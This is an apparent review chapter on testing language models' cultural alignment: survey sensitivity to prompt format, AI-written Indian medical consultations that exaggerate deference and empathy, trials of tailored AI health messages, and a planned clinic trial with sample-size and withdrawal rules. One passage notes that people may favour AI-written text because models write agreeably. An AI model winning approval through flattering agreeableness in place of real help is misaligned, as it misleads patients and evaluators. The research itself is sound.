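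A model's answers about its values may poorly predict how it acts, so the researchers also gave the models a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers then asked the five models in different ways which letters they preferred.

| What changed | Size of the effect, from the least to the most affected dimension | Dimensions with a clear effect (p < 0.01) |
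|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters, or rating each separately | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Four, five or six answer options | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Explaining the choice before rating, or only rating | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The researchers calculated the effects for the two three-way changes differently from the others, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Some of the changes are also less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest, since a career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably prefer different letters. People's survey answers shift with the format too, and the study did not test people on the same variations to see whether their answers shift less.

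Another experiment tested whether a model's match with a culture on a few dimensions predicts its match on the rest. The models answered a values survey on behalf of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped similar countries together, first using all six of Hofstede's dimensions and then every smaller set. Groupings based on very few dimensions agreed with the full grouping about as well as chance. The same was true of real survey data from those countries, so one or two scales are too few to judge a culture by, whether the answers come from models or people.

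Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With an ordinary prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. By this measure, Nigerians' answers would be a better guide to what Japanese people think than the answers of a model told to be Japanese. Part of the gap may come from the method, because a model has to pick one of four options while a country's average can fall anywhere on the scale.

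The last experiment shows how easily a researcher could choose the result by running two versions of a test and publishing only one. Earlier work had used forced-choice questions and reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. Without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added one, it chose "no preference" for every pair. It's not obvious which format is more revealing, since a forced choice may create a preference that wasn't there, and a neutral option may let the model give a safe answer it learned in training.

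Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before running such tests, and that others try to overturn the results. They do not consider the tests "fundamentally invalid". All five models are now well out of date. Newer ones may answer more consistently, but a developer would have to check that before relying on a survey score.

### Judging replies in context

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that no single score can settle whether a model fits a culture. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink means something. He called an account that includes such meanings "thick description". By analogy, Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs", which take account of cues such as formality, respect and what a user is hinting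 at. A model may answer 90 percent of cultural questions correctly and still be unable to produce such outputs.

In the cultural competence critique, cultural alignment has three conditions. The model must adequately represent one limited cultural setting, be able to produce layered replies, and fit each reply to the user's context and intent. If this is right, alignment exists only in individual conversations, because the same reply may suit one user and offend another. The critique therefore recommends feedback from diverse users, ethnographic study of how people use the system in real life, and repeated testing.

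This argument has no experiment behind it to show that such methods find problems that benchmarks miss. The methods may also be hard for developers to use. A developer who has to choose quickly between two versions of a model needs to compare them on the same terms, and detailed observations about individual conversations may not be enough to decide between them.

AlKhamissi and colleagues offer a partial way to combine the two. Community members would help write the scenarios, check whether the scoring criteria make sense locally, and decide which disagreements matter, and the test would record those disagreements. Several benchmarks instead treat the majority's answer as correct. One of them, Social Chemistry 101, collected people's differing explanations of social norms but still trains models on the most common answers. Samiksha, the health test that Indian community members helped build,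 takes the participatory approach. However, members who write a test still judge replies on behalf of other members, who may want something else.

### When a model overdoes the culture

Judges of open-ended replies can also mistake familiar cultural signs for a good fit with the community. Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) compared real, acted and AI-written medical consultations in *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*. Developers train and test note-taking software for doctors on acted and AI-written consultations because recordings of real patients are scarce.

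The real consultations were in Telugu, a language of southern India, and came from a healthcare provider's private collection. The researchers had Gemini 3.7 Flash write 160 consultations each in Telugu, Hindi and English, and told it to make the Telugu and Hindi ones culturally appropriate for an Indian clinic. GPT-5.1 then coded every conversation for features such as interruptions and expressions of empathy. Its codes closely matched those of two people, though they checked only ten conversations per language.

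| Feature | Real Telugu | AI-written Telugu | American, written by health professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's words for each word from the patient | 0.79 | 2.59 | 2.06 |
| Doctor's turns that instruct or ask closed questions without giving a reason | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Doctor's turns that interrupt the patient | 23% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Patient's turns that address the doctor as "sir", "doctor" or similar | 16.7% | 36.4% | 2.2% |
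| Doctor's turns with explicit empathy | 3.3% | 41.2% | 18.3% |

In the first three rows, the AI-written Telugu consultations look American. The doctor does most of the talking, gives reasons and never interrupts, whereas real patients talked more than their doctors and were often interrupted. The model also made patients too deferential. They said "sir" or "doctor" more than twice as often as real patients did. The AI-written Hindi consultations differed from acted ones in much the same way. Doctors in the AI-written Indian consultations sometimes called a patient "brother", "sister" or "son" when the word didn't fit the patient's sex or age.

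The model also exaggerated differences between men and women. In its Indian consultations, female patients sought reassurance 14 percentage points more often than male patients, and doctors gave them fewer direct instructions. In the real Telugu consultations, these differences were small or reversed. A rater who checked whether the AI-written conversations "sounded Indian" might well have approved of them because of the features the model had exaggerated.

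Not all of this is specific to India, since the same model's American consultations also contained more empathy and more forms of address than those written by professionals. Overly agreeable patients also seem to be a common fault. *Co-designing a Chatbot for Culturally Competent Clinical Communication* (Radovanović and Li, 2025) reports the same problem in virtual patients for British medical students. Shailya and colleagues had no real American recordings and could not account for region, class or the presence of relatives. Their results also concern a model that writes both sides of a conversation, and a chatbot may behave differently with a real patient. Real consultations are not necessarily examples of good care, either. A patient whose doctor interrupts constantly might prefer the AI-written version, so matching what doctors do is a different goal from giving patients what they want.

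### The case for keeping benchmarks

Despite these faults, benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. A developer can run thousands of questions on every new version overnight, whereas a study with patients takes months, and the model it tests may no longer exist when it ends. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that surveys remain attractive because they let researchers compare many populations and models.

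Benchmarks can also catch gross failures. Zhou and colleagues mention shopping agents that might buy food forbidden by a user's religion, and image generators that show the wrong country's money. We can tell that these are mistakes without a randomised trial. Likewise, if a health chatbot's advice doesn't reflect that a patient fasting for Ramadan won't take tablets at noon, the clinic should fix the chatbot before any patient uses it.

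A well-made test gives good reason to hold back a model that scores low but only weak reason to release one that scores high. CCBENCH, the health test with simulated patients, has the same limit, because a reply that meets every check still hasn't helped a real person. AlKhamissi and colleagues say it is still an open question whether better benchmarks lead to better results in real use.

### Trials with real people

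Most trials of culturally adapted AI from 2025 and 2026 asked participants what they thought of a text or what they intended to do. Few measured health, and none of the trials described here recorded what participants did afterward.

*Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* (Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson, 2026) tested one-minute video ads for an online nutrition programme. The researchers randomly assigned 230 Somali American adolescents in Minnesota to watch either an ad made for their community or one like the health ads they usually see. Both kinds were made with AI tools, so the trial tested the tailoring, not the use of AI. Somali American students and teenagers helped with the content. The tailored ads scored 0.23 points higher for personal relevance on a five-point scale, about 0.7 points higher for liking on a nine-point scale, and 0.38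 points higher for intention to use the programme on a seven-point scale. The tailored ads did not make participants think more about the message. The researchers did not check whether participants later used the programme.

The tailoring had a stronger effect on the intentions of adolescents who identified more strongly as Somali. This finding is uncertain because the researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the main results, and nearly everyone in the sample identified strongly. But we would expect this pattern if a version made for a community suits its most typical members best.

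In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), 915 American adults who had never had bowel cancer screening received no message, material written by experts, one AI-written message tailored to their demographic details, or a conversation with a chatbot. On a 100-point scale, intention to take a stool test rose by 12.9 to 13.8 points with the two AI versions and by 7.5 with the experts' material. The chatbot did no better than the single message, although people spent three minutes longer with it. The study had no untailored AI message, so the advantage may not have come from tailoring. It is also unknown how many people got screened.

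Some studies compare AI with human writers. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) asked 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, mostly in Sweden and Denmark, to rate therapy exercises that either AI or a Syrian-born psychologist had translated and adapted. Each participant rated two texts without knowing who had adapted them. In the first round, the AI versions averaged about 18.5 out of 25 for cultural relevance and the psychologist's about 16.4. In the second round there was no clear difference. Acceptability ratings were about equal in both rounds. The study included only one psychologist, no unadapted text and nobody in treatment. In *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context*, Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues (2025) had 186 people in the United Arab Emirates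 rate road safety messages for clarity and quality, but these ratings give little evidence of how people drive.

People may rate a model highly partly because of its tone. *Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence* suggests that people may like AI-written reminders because language models tend to write agreeably. A randomised trial is testing whether those reminders get people to take their tablets.

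The largest trial of a chatbot developed with a community did not test the community's contribution, because every participant used the same chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, developed the chatbot with 36 patients, carers and health workers, then tested it with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. They randomised only whether participants first watched short videos on how to talk to it. Assessors who did not know who had seen the videos used the conversations to score participants' awareness of their health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without. Rural participants gained less than urban ones (0.53 against 0.73 points).

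But the two groups hardly differed when participants rated their own awareness (3.79 and 3.72). Researchers who relied on self-ratings, as many do when evaluating clinician training, would have concluded that the videos had no effect on awareness.

A small pilot trial came closer to the right comparison because, unusually, it included both a default model and a measure of health. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, assigned 60 Afghan women to standard GPT-4, to GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic, non-judgemental and sensitive to trauma, or to a waiting list. They measured anxiety and depression before and after, and concluded that the instructions mattered more than the model alone. But the instructions were about supportive listening, not Afghan norms, and a trial with about 20 women per group can reliably detect only very large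 effects, of around 0.9 standard deviations or more.

### A trial planned before the model

Suppose the city clinic from the earlier example has found that values do explain part of the gap for its Peruvian patients. It wants to know whether a community-aligned chatbot would help people who have just received a prescription for blood pressure tablets. It compares three versions:

- a default model,
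- a model aligned with the Peruvian community, which tends to start from the family's view,
- a model that first asks each patient how they would like to make decisions and whom they want involved.

All three should use the same underlying model, respond in equally good Spanish, and have the same information about local prices and opening hours. Otherwise the aligned model might do better just because it has information about which pharmacy is cheapest. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that many trials compare an engaging chatbot with something much weaker, such as minimal educational material.

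The clinic and community members choose and publish the outcomes before anyone builds the aligned model. This prevents the developer from searching twenty results for one that looks good, or from training the model to do well on the chosen questionnaire while neglecting everything else. Members should have a real say in the choice, since they may care about something the clinic would not think to measure.

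| Outcome | How the clinic measures it |
|---|---|
| Task success | A clinician who doesn't know which version the patient used checks whether the patient's question got a correct and usable answer |
| Understanding | The next day, patients explain in their own words when to take the tablets and when to seek help |
| Later action (the main outcome) | Pharmacy records show whether the patient collected the second month's tablets |
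| Feeling stereotyped | Someone from outside the clinic privately asks whether the chatbot assumed things about the patient because of their background |
| Results for dissenters | All of the above, for patients who said before the trial that they did not want their family involved |

The clinic has to ask about family involvement before assigning anyone to a chatbot, because talking to the chatbot might change the answer. It also has to keep patients who give up during the opening questions in the results for the model that asks them. Otherwise the results would miss one of the main drawbacks of asking, which is that some patients quit.

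A full-length trial that uses a default model as the comparison is feasible when the system already has users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 American adults through a health app and compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two more structured ones. Its participants answered questions immediately after the conversation, but the clinic's trial would have to follow people for longer.

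### How many people the trial needs

Suppose half the patients using the default model collect their second month's tablets, and the clinic hopes to raise this to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85\,(0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

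patients, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. This is enough for one planned comparison. If the clinic wants to compare all three versions with one another and tightens the significance level to allow for the extra chances of a false positive, it needs about 515 per group.

The formula assumes that the clinic assigns patients individually, which is easier with software than with clinicians, who can pick up habits from each other. But patients talk to each other, and relatives may share a phone. If the clinic instead assigns whole parishes or neighbourhood groups of 20, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95 and each arm of the trial needs about 750 people.

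Dissenters need their own sample-size calculation, because if they make up a fifth of the community, a group of 385 will include only 77 of them. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) illustrates the problem with an experiment on 2,400 people in six countries. The experiment could detect differences as small as 0.16 standard deviations in the whole sample, but only differences of 0.40 or more within a single country, where each group had about 100 people.

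The following invented results show why this matters. The figures are the shares of patients who collected their tablets.

| Patients | Default model | Community-aligned model | Model that asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80% of the community) | 50% | 66% | 59% |
| Dissenters (20%) | 50% | 36% | 56% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 58.4% |

Overall, the community-aligned model reaches the clinic's target and has the best result, but among dissenters it does 14 points worse than the default. With 77 dissenters in each group, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from a loss of about 30 points to a gain of about 2, so a report could truthfully call it "not significant". With 390 in each group, the interval narrows to a loss of between about 7 and 21 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

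The clinic should therefore recruit extra dissenters and then weight the results so that dissenters count for a fifth of the total. To find 390 dissenters for each of three groups, it would have to question nearly 6,000 patients, and many communities are too small for that. A small community could accept a less precise answer, run the trial for longer or interview dissenters in depth. If it finds no significant difference among 20 dissenters, it should not treat that as evidence that they are safe.

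### When to withdraw the model

The clinic and the community should also agree in advance on what would make them withdraw the aligned model. They should suspend it immediately, without waiting for the trial to end, for failures such as telling a relative a patient's diagnosis without permission or advising a patient to stop taking essential tablets because the community distrusts them.

For the main outcome, they could agree to keep the model only if the results rule out a loss of more than 10 points among dissenters. The results in the invented example don't rule this out, so the clinic withdraws the model despite its better overall result. About 390 dissenters per group would give a harmless model a good chance of passing this test. The 10-point limit is a judgement about how much harm to a minority is acceptable, and dissenters should help set it.

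The aligned model should also be dropped if patients understand their treatment less well than with the default, or if clearly more of them feel stereotyped, even if patients collect more tablets. A patient may follow a chatbot's recommendation because it invoked her family's authority. If the aligned model performs the same as the default on every outcome, there is little reason to keep paying for it.

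In the example, the clinic would replace the aligned model with the one that asks first. The overall result is 1.6 points lower than with the aligned model, but both the majority and the dissenters do better than with the default. Members who prefer the community's version could still choose it. The clinic would also have to rerun its benchmarks after each update to the underlying model. If the answers on family involvement change noticeably, it should go back to the version it tested until a new trial is complete.
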